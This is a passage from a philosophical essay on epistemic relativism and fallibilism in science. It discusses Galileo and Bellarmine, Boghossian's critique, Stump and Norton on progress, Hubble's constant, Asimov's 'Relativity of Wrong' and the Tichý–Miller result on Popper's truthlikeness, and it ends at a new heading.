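In a *notional confrontation*, a group cannot move from one system to the other by rational comparison, though it might convert without losing its grip on reality. Kusch finds it hard to imagine Galileo or his opponent producing an argument that would have convinced the other. Rorty thought it took three centuries of rhetoric to persuade us that Galileo was right.

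In the 2016 list, *symmetry* means that nobody should rank the systems. This may be only a rule of method, that historians should investigate Bellarmine's and Galileo's beliefs in the same way. It may also mean that there is no neutral way to evaluate the two systems, that both are equally correct, or that the question of appraising a foreign system does not arise. Kusch's later *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science* replaces exclusiveness and notional confrontation with similar elements called conflict and conversion. It also says that no single element is sufficient for relativism, which is hard to reconcile with Bloor's claim that rejecting absolutes is sufficient.

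The case supports some of these elements better than others. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has a full set of phases, like the moon. In Ptolemy's earth-centred system, Venus never reaches the far side of the sun, so it should never look nearly full. Jesuit astronomers confirmed the observation, and both sides could conclude by their own standards that Ptolemy was wrong about Venus. The phases did not settle whether the earth moves, because they also fit Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth. A relativist can say that the two sides found common ground, not a standpoint outside all systems. But that common ground allowed some rational comparison, so notional confrontation is at best true of particular questions at particular times.

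### The problem of the criterion

The ancient problem of the criterion gives relativists an argument that doesn't depend on any historical case. To justify a belief, we must use some method, and that method needs justifying too. Suppose Galileo believes Jupiter has moons because he has seen them through his telescope, and a doubter asks why he trusts the telescope. He can point it at a distant church tower and walk over to check what he saw. But this tests the telescope only on earth, and someone who thinks the heavens obey different laws may doubt that the result carries over. If Galileo offers a theory of light, the doubter can ask what supports the theory, and so on without end. If he says the telescope is reliable because it reveals Jupiter's moons, he is arguing in a circle.

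Some philosophers reply that certain principles or observations justify themselves. Barnes and Bloor think the relativist's justifications will stop at something with only local credibility. Bloor adds that if absolutists may defend their system with circular arguments, so may everyone else. For example, Bellarmine's followers could defend their trust in scripture by quoting scripture.

The same problem can lead to scepticism, since a sceptic would say that a justification that stops at a local assumption is no justification. Kusch notes that some people turn to relativism as a remedy, but relativism works by lowering the requirement for justification, which a sceptic is unlikely to accept.

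Even if nobody can establish neutrally that their system is best, it does not follow that no system is best. To draw that conclusion, the relativist needs to assume that if absolute facts about justification existed, people could come to have justified beliefs about them. Paul Boghossian, a leading critic of relativism, grants this assumption. A fallibilist might not, because we may be unable to establish some facts about which methods are reliable.

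### Kuhn and Feyerabend

Relativists took several of their ideas from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists learn their trade more from exemplars, or model solutions to problems, than from explicit rules. Barnes, Bloor and Kusch hold that applying a concept or standard to a new case always means deciding which past examples the case most resembles, and that different groups may reasonably decide differently. Kuhn also compared the change of allegiance in a scientific revolution to a conversion. He called rival frameworks incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common language for stating and comparing all their claims. Norris, in *Truth, Science and Growth of Knowledge*, objects that if frameworks were so closed to outsiders, historians could not do what Kuhn tried to do, which was to understand the scientific reasons for a revolution.

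In *Against Method* (1975), Paul Feyerabend used Galileo's career to argue that scientists have made progress by breaking every rule of method that philosophers recommend. For example, Galileo trusted his telescope before he had an adequate theory of how it worked. Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" made him notorious, but he later explained that it was a joke about the only rule left for someone who insists on universal rules. Kusch cites passages in three of Feyerabend's books that reject the idea that all views are equally valid.

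Kuhn denied that he was a relativist in the 1969 Postscript to his book. He admitted that comparing rival theorists to different language communities might suggest that both were right, and that this would be relativism if applied to cultures. But he thought science was different. He imagined the history of the sciences as a branching evolutionary tree, and argued that an uncommitted observer could tell which of two theories on the same branch came later by signs such as its accuracy and the number of problems it solved. He considered himself a firm believer in progress, although he did not think that successive theories come closer to the truth about what nature is really like.

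Kuhn's observer needs only to tell which of two scientific theories came later. That doesn't require judging the later one better, just as a historian of fashion could date dresses by their hemlines without preferring the newer ones. If anybody could see that later theories are better, Kuhn would have a neutral ranking and would not be a relativist. But to show that they are better, he relies on the values of scientists, for whom the point of the work is to solve problems accurately. A relativist can agree that science improves by scientists' own standards.

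### Progress by a community's own standards

For a relativist, progress can mean improvement by standards the community already holds. In 1627 Johannes Kepler published tables that predicted the positions of the planets much more accurately than earlier ones. An astronomer who denied that the earth moves could still count this as progress, because he too wanted accurate predictions and could treat the moving earth as a useful fiction. So relativists can regard today's science as better than the science of 1700, not merely different, because it is better by our standards and, in accuracy, by the standards of 1700 as well.

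A change in the standards themselves is harder to assess. Astronomers eventually stopped treating scripture as evidence about the heavens, which counts as an improvement by modern standards but not by Bellarmine's. Kusch suggests that a community considering a new principle can ask whether it would help their inquiries, make their beliefs more coherent or suit their values. A reform that passes such tests is progress by the community's existing standards. After many reforms, though, people may hold standards that their predecessors would have rejected, even if each generation approved of the next change. The relativist can call each reform progress but cannot say, in any neutral sense, that the whole series was an improvement.

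Bloor told Briatte that some theories are better approximations than others, and he accepts that an independent material world exists. These views are consistent with his relativism if it concerns justification and not the world. A planet's position doesn't depend on how we measure it, but our reasons for thinking that one astronomical table comes closer to that position depend on local ways of measuring. Paksi argues that Bloor ties his relativism to materialism to distinguish it from the kind that denies scientific progress.

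### Boghossian's critique and the replies

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Boghossian defines relativism about justification by three claims.

- There are no absolute facts about what a piece of evidence justifies.
- When someone says that evidence justifies a belief, the claim can be true only if it means that the evidence justifies the belief according to the system that person accepts.
- There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make any of them more correct than the others.

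Boghossian equates the last claim with equal validity, the thesis that all epistemic systems are equally good. Bloor told Briatte that this thesis was "a fantasy construction in the minds of the critics". In his view, the critics mistook equal curiosity about true and false beliefs for the view that such beliefs are equally valid. His rule of symmetry requires sociologists to treat true and false beliefs alike, which presupposes that there is a difference between them. Kusch says most avowed relativists reject equal validity, and are therefore free to criticise other cultures, learn from them and recognise piecemeal progress.

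Bloor and Kusch are right that relativists need not accept the slogan that all systems are equally good. Calling systems equally good ranks them as tied, and a relativist who thinks that no neutral ranking exists should not do that. But Boghossian's actual formulation is only that no facts make one system more correct than another. This is close to Kusch's own view that there is no neutral way to evaluate systems, so the reply does not answer Boghossian's other objections.

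One of those objections is that relativism is incoherent. In the traditional version, relativists refute themselves. If their view is objectively justified, it is false, and if it is justified only by their own standards, nobody else has a reason to accept it. Boghossian finds this version unconvincing because relativists and their readers may share standards. He thinks a different version succeeds. If no higher standard constrains which standards people choose, relativists cannot fault him for choosing ones by which relativism is unjustified. A relativist could reply that people mostly inherit their standards and cannot pick them to suit a conclusion.

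Boghossian also describes a relativist who meets Otto, a man who believes in ghosts because of fairy tales. To call Otto's belief unjustified is to say that he ought not to hold it. But if the relativist says only that the belief is unjustified according to her own system, she is merely describing that system, which even Otto could do. Kusch answers that the relativist can call the belief unjustified without mentioning her system. He argues that a system of shared standards must be in place for the statement to be true, but the statement is not about that system. He adds that absolutists have an epistemic system too, so if relativists must mention theirs in every judgement, so must absolutists.

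This answer lets relativists criticise Otto in ordinary language, but it creates another difficulty. If belief in ghosts is unjustified, then Otto is mistaken to think it justified. Yet as a theorist, the relativist holds that Otto has made no mistake by his own standards and is not wrong by any neutral standard. Defenders distinguish the point of view of the person judging Otto from that of the theorist. Boghossian thinks that anyone who held both would suffer cognitive dissonance. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a belief can violate one set of standards while meeting another. But the relativist has to explain why the judgement should still matter to someone who has the theory in mind.

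Boghossian's argument about Bellarmine is weaker. He argues that the cardinal trusted his eyes about whether the sun was shining, so it would have been arbitrary to prefer scripture on other questions about the heavens. He concludes that either Bellarmine's system was incoherent, or he trusted the Bible on the basis of ordinary evidence and shared our fundamental principles. Kusch replies that Bellarmine had reasons for the distinction, since the leading physics of the day separated the heavens from the region below the moon, and nobody could observe the earth's motion. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) also think Boghossian misdescribes the sense in which Bellarmine's and Galileo's ways of knowing might be equally valid.

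Boghossian's best reply to the problem of the criterion is that people are entitled to use the epistemic system they already have, unless they meet an alternative impressive enough to make them doubt it. Kusch accepts this entitlement but says it covers only a system's relative correctness. His test case is William Alston, a respected philosopher who held that mystical experience can justify beliefs about God. Kusch cannot accept Alston's principle, but he also cannot refute it without assuming his own standards, and he calls relativism the natural response.

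But a fallibilist who met Alston could take the disagreement just as seriously by becoming less certain about which of them was right, while leaving open whether one system is better. To prefer relativism, Kusch needs a reason to think that this question has no answer, and his failure to convince Alston doesn't give him one.

In *De-idealizing Disagreement, Rethinking Relativism*, Kinzel and Kusch (2017) complain that philosophers have reduced the Galileo affair to a caricature. They turn to the seventeenth-century dispute between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes over whether Boyle's air pump could produce a vacuum. Boyle and Hobbes also disagreed about whether the pump leaked, who counted as a reliable witness and how natural philosophers could help to keep the peace, and each used his answer to one question to support his answers to the others. Kinzel and Kusch conclude that relativists should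 think of such disagreements as rationally resolvable but contingent: good reasons can settle them, but events could have led equally rational people to settle them differently. Relativists who accept this no longer need to claim that rivals cannot reason with each other. An absolutist can accept that Hobbes might have won the argument but still ask how long his victory would have lasted as people built better pumps.

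## Fallibilism without relativism

An absolutist believes that the standards for judging an air pump hold for everyone, and so would expect better pumps to expose Hobbes's mistake eventually. Some fallibilists expect the same result even though they reject every absolute, including fixed rules of scientific method. They still hold that some theories and practices are better than others. In *Pragmatism and Post-Truth*, Fennell offers a position of this kind as a way to avoid both radical scepticism and relativism.

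### Peirce's fallibilism

Peirce argued for fallibilism in a manuscript of about 1897. He thought that whenever we reason about the world we judge a whole collection by a sample, as a merchant might judge a shipload of wheat by a few handfuls. The merchant cannot be certain about the cargo, because the grain at the bottom may be different. He cannot state the exact proportion of bad grain either, since a sample of a hundred grains can only give a whole-number percentage. And even if every grain in his hand is sound, he cannot conclude that every grain in the ship is. Peirce concluded that reasoning never gives us absolute certainty, exactitude or universality, and that we have no other way to get them. He limited this claim to questions of fact and left open whether people can be certain about the creations of their own minds.

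Peirce did not think that fallibilism left science without a direction. He sometimes described the truth as the opinion that inquirers would eventually settle on. In the philosopher Cheryl Misak's restatement, a true belief is one that nobody would ever improve on, however far they inquired. Stump, in *Lessons from Pragmatism for Philosophers of Science*, doubts that a consistent fallibilist can say this. He argues that inquiry has no end, because somebody can always reopen a question, and that nobody can foresee whether even our best theory will survive. But a fallibilist can accept Misak's formula, because a belief could meet it without anyone being able to tell. The formula still doesn't help today's scientists decide whether their new theory improves on the old one.

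### Lakatos's challenge to Feyerabend

*Weird Fallibilism* (Harman, 2024) describes a dispute over this difficulty between the philosopher Imre Lakatos and his friend Paul Feyerabend. Both men called themselves fallibilists, but Lakatos charged that Feyerabend's position amounted to scepticism. Feyerabend could describe how scientists had replaced one theory with another, but without a standard for comparing the two, he could not call the change progress. Lakatos thought that a fallibilist also had to account for progress.

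Lakatos judged research programmes, which are series of theories with a common core. A programme is progressive while its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions succeed. It degenerates when its defenders merely adjust it to fit known facts. Newtonian astronomers made progress when they predicted and found Neptune. They had less success with Mercury, whose orbit differed slightly from their calculations. After failing to find Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain the difference, some of them proposed clouds of dust near the sun with just enough mass to remove it.

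Feyerabend replied that a degenerating programme may recover, as Lakatos admitted, so scientists can never use the standard to decide when to give one up. This is a serious objection if the standard is meant to guide scientists' choices. It matters less if we only want to compare how two programmes have done so far, just as we can say which football team is ahead at half-time even though the other may still win.

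It is harder to explain why successful predictions should count as a gain in knowledge. Lakatos argued that Popper needed some principle, however conjectural, to connect success in tests with truth, because otherwise science would be only a game with strict rules. A fallibilist who wants to defend scientific progress therefore needs a way to rank theories and a reason to care about the ranking.

### Which parts of relativism Stump accepts

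Bloor thinks anyone who rejects absolutes is already a relativist. Stump replies by going through Kusch's list of the elements of relativism and asking which ones a pragmatist can accept. He uses "pragmatist" to mean someone who rejects all absolutes and foundations and judges theories by their practical effects.

He readily accepts plurality, because someone who thinks their own system may be wrong has already allowed for an alternative. He also accepts that two systems can exclude each other, but denies that this prevents one from being better. He says people may sometimes be unable to move between systems by rational comparison, but relativists have to show this for each domain and cannot assume it for science as a whole. He accepts dependence only in part, agreeing that we need some practice to formulate and assess a belief, but denying that the practice usually settles whether the belief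 is justified.

Stump disagrees with relativists about symmetry. He thinks we can rank systems by how well they work in a particular domain, even though sociologists may study them all on equal terms. His example is a physicist who accepts today's photon theory and looks back at the old dispute between wave and particle theories of light. This physicist has a point of view but can still be neutral between the two sides.

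The example supports less than Stump needs. A referee from a third country is neutral between two football teams because both have agreed to play football. If the teams disagreed about which game to play, her nationality would not help her settle the dispute. Likewise, a modern physicist can be neutral between wave and particle theories, but she judges them by the standards of modern physics.

Kusch also lists some views that often accompany relativism but are not essential to it. Stump agrees that people hold the systems they do by historical accident, and that no system rests on absolute foundations. He thinks we should tolerate other systems, within limits. Opponents of vaccination are wrong, and their mistake leads to deaths, but they presumably want to stay healthy too, so an argument with them can start from that aim.

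### Hacking and Kusch on where answers come from

Stump mainly argues that a scientific practice raises questions but does not contain the answers. He takes this argument from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who studied what he called styles of reasoning, such as the statistical style. According to Hacking, a style determines which statements can be true or false, but not which are true. Once people have a live question and a way of addressing it, "aspects of the world determine what the answer is".

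For example, before anyone thought statistically, it would have made little sense to ask whether the average household in a city was shrinking. People had to invent averages and decide what counted as a household before they could use a census to answer the question, but they could not choose what the answer would be.

Kusch accepts that traditions ask different questions and that scientists usually assume their questions have definite answers, but he objects that this assumption may be false. Hacking's argument does not show that such answers exist outside "the realm of negotiations, interests, contingency and history". Census officials, for example, have to decide whether a student belongs to her parents' household and how to estimate the number of people who never returned the form, and even careful rules will leave some cases open.

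Stump grants that nobody can step outside history. But he replies that results can still surprise the people who obtain them, which would be impossible if their practice already contained the results. He quotes William James's remark that "experience has ways of boiling over".

The census suggests that each of them is partly right. The average household size depends partly on decisions about students and missing forms, but no plausible set of decisions would produce an average of ten people per household in a city of small flats. To establish relativism, Kusch needs to show that negotiation leaves no neutral way to tell good answers from bad ones, not just that it affects the answer.

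The sociologist Harry Collins described a problem that could lead to this conclusion. He thought that scientists who test a new instrument on disputed results face the same circle as Galileo did with his telescope. Stump replies that scientists can sometimes check an instrument using a theory unrelated to the dispute. Biologists trust a microscope because of optics, which does not depend on their theories about cells. This breaks the circle in that case, but an independent theory may not always be available, and Galileo didn't have one.

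Stump also argues that scientific disputes rarely last. Sometimes one side gives in because unwelcome results persist, as one group of particle physicists did in a case the historian Peter Galison studied. Sometimes the dissenters become marginal, as the astronomer Herbert Dingle did after he rejected Einstein's theory of relativity. Stump thinks only disputes that stay open support the relativist. But a dispute that ended because the dissenters had lost their allies would also support Bloor, who wants to explain agreement socially. To use Dingle's case, Stump would have to show that Dingle lost support because of the evidence.

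### Shahryari's criticisms and Stump's answers

The philosopher Shahram Shahryari replied to Stump in 2023 with two criticisms. One was that fallibilism cannot be a third position between absolutism and relativism, because it is compatible with both. An absolutist can believe in absolute criteria for knowledge and still admit that any claim that meets them could be false.

*Pragmatism Versus Social Construction* (Stump, 2023) answers that such an absolutist still treats the criteria as fixed, whereas Stump thinks they are fallible too. If we could be wrong about a criterion, it could change, so it is not absolute. He adds that his pragmatism explicitly rejects absolutes, so he doesn't need to derive their rejection from fallibilism.

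This answer, like Bloor's argument, conflates certainty with independence from anyone's standards. An absolutist can believe that there is a correct answer to how much simplicity should count in favour of a theory and still suspect that we have it wrong. So Shahryari is right that fallibilism does not exclude absolutism. Stump nearly concedes this when he says that he may have overstated the power of fallibilism alone, and that his disagreement with Harvey Siegel, who defends fallible absolutes, may be largely about words.

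Bloor had compared absolutism and relativism to theism and atheism, with nothing in between. In his original article, Stump points out that there are also agnostics, and says that a consistent fallibilist does not know whether absolutes exist. This more modest position is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere that there are none. But it is all he needs, because people can use a standard to rank theories without deciding whether it is absolute, just as a carpenter can compare two planks with a tape measure without having a theory of length.

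Shahryari also criticized Stump's appeal to experience. He said relativists do not deny that experience helps to justify beliefs, only that it can settle disputes between people who work within different frameworks. By claiming that it can, he argued, Stump treats the values of his own "tribe" as absolutely valid.

Stump answers that his argument is mainly negative. Relativists who want to show that science is always relative need a general argument, and he thinks the possibility of surprise removes the one they have, so they must argue case by case. Bloor has another general argument, that some alternative theory will always fit the evidence, so social factors must explain why scientists chose the theory they did. Stump replies that logic guarantees only that alternatives are possible, not that any of them is good enough to compete. He cites Duhem, who wrote that a day comes when good sense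 favours one side so clearly that the other gives up, although pure logic would let it continue. Stump adds that social explanations have the same weakness, since more than one will usually fit the historical record.

That last point is good, but Shahryari describes relativism more accurately than Stump does. Bloor already holds that the material world helps cause beliefs, so he can accept that experiments surprise people. Two communities may be equally surprised by an observation and still disagree about what it shows. Duhem's good sense is not a problem for Bloor either, because he would ask why a community found one choice sensible. *Critique of the Negation of Relativism by Appealing to Observation* (2025) also concludes that observation, as Stump conceives it, is not enough to refute relativism.

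### Whether experience is a hidden absolute

Stump asks whether consistency with experience has become his new absolute. He says everybody relies on experience, and even someone who claims to believe only the Bible has to look before crossing the street. But he thinks the instruction to consult experience has no specific content, so it is not an absolute of the traditional kind.

The drawback of this answer is that a standard without content gives scientists no basis for favouring one theory over another. Before they can use it, they have to decide, as part of their practice, which observations count, how accurate a prediction must be and what to do when results conflict.

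An observation from 1631 shows how experience can nevertheless be neutral. Kepler had predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the sun that November. In Paris, Pierre Gassendi projected the sun's image through a telescope and saw a small black dot. He took it for a sunspot at first, because he expected Mercury to look much bigger, but it moved too fast to be one. Gassendi needed a telescope, a prediction and some knowledge of sunspots to recognise the planet, but none of these had led him to expect it to look so small. Even astronomers who thought the earth stood still could count the observation as a success for Kepler.

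Experience was neutral here because both sides had accepted the same test. The test would not have mattered to someone who did not care where Mercury was, and Stump has no argument that would oblige such a person to care. So experience, in his sense, serves as a standard that many communities share, perhaps all of them. Even universal agreement would not make it absolute, because it might not hold for a community that rejected it.

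This is enough to rank theories for particular purposes. Stump thinks, for instance, that Western medicine is clearly better in some areas but that Chinese medicine may be better for chronic pain. Ranking theories this way goes further than Kusch's full relativism allows, because Kusch says a relativist cannot accept a neutral ranking of practices, even one without a unique winner. But Stump answers only part of Lakatos's challenge. He does not explain why a higher-ranked theory is more likely to be true, and he regards the statement that science aims at truth as empty.

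### Norton's inductive fallibilism

Norton keeps the connection with truth, since he holds that strong inductive support makes a claim very likely, though never certain, to be true. In *Applications of small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) compares scientists to a 20-year-old man who, according to American life tables, can expect to live another 20,319 days. If the man concludes every morning that he will not die that day, he will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. He would be foolish to give up the habit because of that one failure.

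Scientists draw so many conclusions that some will be wrong even if each is very well supported. Suppose they accept a thousand results, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, and that the results are independent of one another. They should expect about ten to be false, and the chance that all thousand are true is about one in 23,000. (Norton would not attach such numbers to theories in general, because he thinks that probabilities apply only where facts about the case warrant them.)

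In Norton's account of scientific progress, scientists at each stage hold some well-supported falsehoods without knowing which they are. New evidence exposes some of them, and scientists replace them with better-supported claims. The new claims will include falsehoods too, so the process continues. Overturning a theory does not mean that its earlier supporters were irrational, since people who follow the evidence scrupulously will still sometimes be wrong.

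Norton concludes that we should define scientific knowledge as whatever has very strong inductive support from experience, without requiring it to be true. He argues that if knowledge required truth, as most philosophers hold, we could never point to a particular scientific result and affirm that we know it. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* he tells a parable about a ruler who builds a Library of Truth and orders the guard to admit only works whose truth is assured. A year later its shelves are empty, and the scholars have secretly filled another library with works that are merely well justified.

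The parable depends on an unusually strict guard. A fallibilist guard would admit a book if there were very strong evidence that it was true. He would let in some false books by mistake, but the shelves would fill up. Norton himself writes in *Small-r realism* (2025) that we should accept the truth of strongly supported claims. If we do, we can also say, fallibly, that we know them in the ordinary sense that requires truth. His definition also has the odd consequence that astronomers in 1800 knew that Newton's law of gravity was exactly right, while we know that it is not. Fallibilists can accept his account of progress without accepting the definition.

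### Hubble's law

Norton finds many cases in which scientists used a flawed method and reached a result that their successors kept. He compares them to an old puzzle about knowledge, told in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, in which someone looks at a stopped clock that reads noon and it happens to be noon. One of his cases is Edwin Hubble's discovery in 1929 that distant galaxies are moving away from us at speeds proportional to their distances:

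*v* = *Hd*

Here *v* is a galaxy's speed, *d* is its distance and *H* is a constant. Hubble put *H* at 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). Astronomers have kept the law but now put *H* at about 70.

Hubble's distances depended on Cepheids, stars that brighten and dim in a regular cycle. The length of the cycle indicates a star's luminosity, *L*, which is the total light it gives off. Its apparent brightness, *b*, falls with the square of its distance, so

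*d* = √(*L* / 4π*b*)

Hubble did not know that there is more than one type of Cepheid, and he used the luminosities of the wrong type. If the stars were four times as luminous as he assumed, every distance based on them would double and *H* would fall from 500 to 250. But the relation between velocity and distance stays linear when all the distances are multiplied by the same number. Norton calls this a saving factor that Hubble could not have anticipated.

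The Cepheids were only part of the error, though Norton's summary attributes all of it to them. In 1952 Walter Baade reported that he could not find a fainter kind of variable star in the Andromeda galaxy. The new 200-inch telescope at Palomar should have shown these stars if the galaxy was as near as Hubble thought. Baade's correction roughly doubled the distances. A few years later Allan Sandage found that some of the "stars" Hubble had used to measure more remote galaxies were clouds of glowing gas, and arrived at a value of about 75 for the Hubble constant.

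### What makes a later judgement better

Norton cannot check Hubble's results directly against the truth, so he relies on the judgement of later scientists. If "corrected" means only that they judged a result wrong, every change of opinion is a correction, even though later judgements are sometimes worse. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the earth from the rate at which it loses heat, and persuaded many geologists to shorten their estimates. By 1897 he favoured 20 to 40 million years. Some earlier geologists had allowed hundreds of millions, which was much closer to today's figure of about 4.5 billion.

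Norton therefore has to say that a later judgement is better when the total evidence supports it more strongly. In Hubble's case, Baade had Hubble's observations as well as his own. He also reasoned from premises that Hubble accepted, such as the fading of light with distance, so Hubble could have recognised the correction as an improvement by his own standards. Later astronomers can also explain how Hubble arrived at 500, but Hubble's distances could not explain why Baade's stars were missing.

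Geology provided a further check. If galaxies have always moved apart at their present speeds, the time since they were all together is 1/*H*. Hubble's value gives about 2 billion years, which would make the universe younger than the earth, while a value of 70 gives about 14 billion. Geologists dated the earth's rocks by radioactive decay, which does not depend on assumptions about Cepheids, just as optics does not depend on assumptions about cells. The modern value is still uncertain, and different methods give conflicting results of about 67 and 73.

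Norton's own theory of induction makes such comparisons harder to interpret. He holds that facts about each subject, rather than universal rules, determine which inferences from experience are good. Chemists can measure the melting point of one sample of pure silver and generalise to all silver, because samples of an element are alike in this respect. Hubble's inference required Cepheids with cycles of the same length to have the same luminosity, and they did not, so it is unclear whether he had strong support for his distances.

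If support depends on the actual facts, Hubble had less of it than he thought, and scientists can be wrong about how well supported their theories are. Norton accepts that scientists must revise their assessments of support when they change their minds about the facts. But he also prefers support to truth as a basis for knowledge because we can ascertain whether we have support, and that now looks no easier than ascertaining the truth. If support depends instead on whatever facts a community accepts, Bellarmine's followers may have had strong support for a stationary earth, and Norton's view is hard to distinguish from relativism.

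Norton's best answer to relativism is that a community's assumptions need support from experience too. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), he considers the threat of "inductive anarchy", in which two sciences contradict each other, each with its own facts and inductive logic, and the same evidence supports both equally well. He expects such a rivalry to be unstable because a science that gains a small lead in evidence can use its newly established facts to support further claims, while its rival must make more and more assumptions that it cannot support.

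A lead might also grow for bad reasons, for instance because funders and students prefer the theory that is ahead. To rule this out, scientists need evidence that does not rely on the leading theory, like the ages of the rocks. Whether they have it varies from one science to another, and Norton says that no general principle can be used to identify which sciences have succeeded.

Another of his cases is harder, because later physicists rejected one of the assumptions behind the original argument. In 1897 J. J. Thomson argued that cathode rays were streams of particles, now called electrons. Magnets bent the rays, and no existing theory of waves allowed for that. Quantum physicists later described electrons as waves that magnets can bend, so his argument against waves failed. But their theory also predicts the deflections he measured, and the interference patterns that electrons form after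 passing through thin metal, which his son George Thomson observed in 1927. By the standards of both generations, the later theory covers more observations.

A relativist could accept all that and still ask whether physicists now have a truer picture of the electron. Norton can reply that the evidence for the quantum account is much stronger than Thomson's evidence against waves was. But he also expects quantum theory to fail in very strong gravitational fields. If both accounts are false, he would have to say that the quantum account is closer to the truth, rather than that it is probably true, and he distrusts such claims. He objects that calling a theory approximately true means saying that something in it is right without saying what.

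## Progress as getting closer to the truth

The science writer Isaac Asimov received a letter from a student of English literature who thought he was too pleased with modern science. The student wrote that people in every century have believed they understood the universe and have been wrong, so all we can say about modern knowledge is that it is wrong too. Asimov (1989) answered in *The Relativity of Wrong* that some mistakes are much bigger than others. People who thought the earth was flat and people who thought it was a sphere were both wrong, but someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad is "wronger than both of them put together".

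Asimov compared the theories by the curvature they give the earth, expressed as how far the surface drops from a flat line over one mile.

| Theory | Fall over one mile |
|---|---|
| Flat earth | 0 inches everywhere |
| Sphere | 8 inches everywhere |
| Flattened sphere | 7.973 to 8.027 inches, depending on the place |

By these figures the flat theory is wrong by about 8 inches and the spherical theory by at most 0.027 inches, an error roughly 300 times smaller. The flattened sphere is not quite right either. In 1958 the satellite Vanguard I showed that the earth bulges slightly more south of the equator than north of it, which changes the curvature by millionths of an inch per mile. (Asimov's own range is a little too narrow. Modern measurements give about 7.97 to 8.05 inches, which leaves the ranking as it was.)

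Asimov thinks the flat-earth theory lasted so long because it was nearly right. The Earth's surface curves away from a flat line by only eight inches over one mile, which is hard to detect. But the drop grows with the square of the distance and reaches about 67 feet over ten miles, too much for a mapmaker or navigator to ignore. He concludes that theories are more often incomplete than wrong, and that scientists gradually refine a good idea as their instruments improve.

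He chose an easy case, because the theories disagree about a single quantity whose value we now know. Even here, how nearly right a theory is depends on whether we measure curvature or radius. A flat surface has zero curvature but an infinite radius, so the flat theory is 8 inches out by the first measure and infinitely far out by the second. The sphere wins by both, but in other comparisons the winner can depend on the measure. Galileo once took part in a dispute about a horse worth a hundred crowns, which one man had valued at ten crowns and another at a thousand. Galileo thought the two estimates equally wrong, since each was off by a factor of ten. A priest named Nozzolini thought the higher one was worse, since it was off by 900 crowns and the other by only 90. If the estimates had been 40 and 190 crowns, Galileo's method would have picked the higher one as better and Nozzolini's the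 lower.

Most theories also make many claims, some true and some false. Norton's complaint about approximate truth applies to these theories, because we need to know which claims are right and how much each one counts.

### Popper's definition and the Tichý–Miller result

Karl Popper tried to give a general definition of closeness to the truth in the early 1960s. He believed that science aims at truth, that it makes progress towards that aim, and that its theories are very likely false. To hold all three beliefs, he needed some false theories to be closer to the truth than others.

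Popper compared theories by their logical consequences. A theory's *truth content* is the set of all its true consequences, and its *falsity content* is the set of all its false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if it meets three conditions:

- A has every true consequence that B has.
- B has every false consequence that A has.
- Either A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

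This definition works well for true theories. "There are eight planets" is closer to the truth than "there are fewer than ten planets", because it implies the second statement and more. But in 1974 the philosophers Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that under it, one false theory can never be closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) set out the proof, which needs only elementary logic, in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*.

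Suppose A and B are both false. Then A has at least one false consequence, *f*. By the third condition, A can be closer to the truth than B in only two ways. First, suppose A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks.

1. A implies both *a* and *f*, so it implies the statement "*a* and *f*".
2. That statement is false, because *f* is false.
3. B does not imply it, because then B would imply *a*.
4. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which breaks the second condition.

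Now suppose instead that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks.

1. The statement "either *f* is false or *g* is true" is true, because *f* is false.
2. B implies this statement, because B implies *g*.
3. A does not imply it, because A implies *f*, and the two together would give *g*.
4. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which breaks the first condition.

Adding any truth to a false theory also adds a falsehood, and removing any falsehood from it also removes a truth. For example, someone who believes there are nine planets might learn that Jupiter is the largest. They would then also hold a new false belief, that there are nine planets and Jupiter is the largest.

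Popper accepted the proof at once. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), he then said that his view of science needed only an intuitive idea of closeness to the truth, not a precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that repairing the definition by comparing only truth contents, and ignoring falsity contents, would make progress too easy. The theory that there are nine planets, all made of green cheese, has more true consequences than the theory that there are nine planets, because it has more consequences of every kind. Anyone could improve a false theory by adding arbitrary claims to it.

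Several philosophers have kept Popper's idea but count only the consequences they consider relevant, excluding artificial combinations such as "*a* and *f*". Others, beginning with Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, have instead asked how similar the world described by a theory is to the actual world.

### Similarity to the actual world

Tichý used the weather as an example. Suppose every day is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, and today is hot, rainy and windy. According to theory A, today is cold, rainy and windy. According to theory B, it is cold, dry and still. Both theories are false. A has one error and B has three, so A is closer to the truth, but Popper's definition could not rank them this way.

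A theory that leaves some matters open fits several kinds of weather, so Graham Oddie averages their distances from the truth. "It is hot" fits four of the eight kinds, which differ from the truth in 0, 1, 1 and 2 respects, for an average of 1. "It is either hot or cold" tells us nothing about the weather, so it fits all eight kinds, and its average is 1.5. Theory A is therefore closer to the truth than this last statement, even though A is false and the statement is true.

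The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto prefers a rule that gives theories more credit for excluding possibilities. It combines the smallest number of errors in any possibility a theory allows with the sum of the errors in all of them. This rule can disagree with Oddie's average, which puts "cold and dry" (2.5) closer to the truth than theory B (3). If we average Niiniluoto's two quantities, B (3) is closer than "cold and dry" (3.5). But Niiniluoto also has a version that puts both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, and he suggests giving the smallest number of errors twice the weight of the sum, which restores Oddie's order.

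According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner regard this as the main defect of the similarity approach, since there seems to be no objective way to choose between the rules. The choice does not affect how A and B rank, because both describe the weather completely and each of these rules puts A first. However, Miller found a way to reverse that ranking too.

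### Miller's objection

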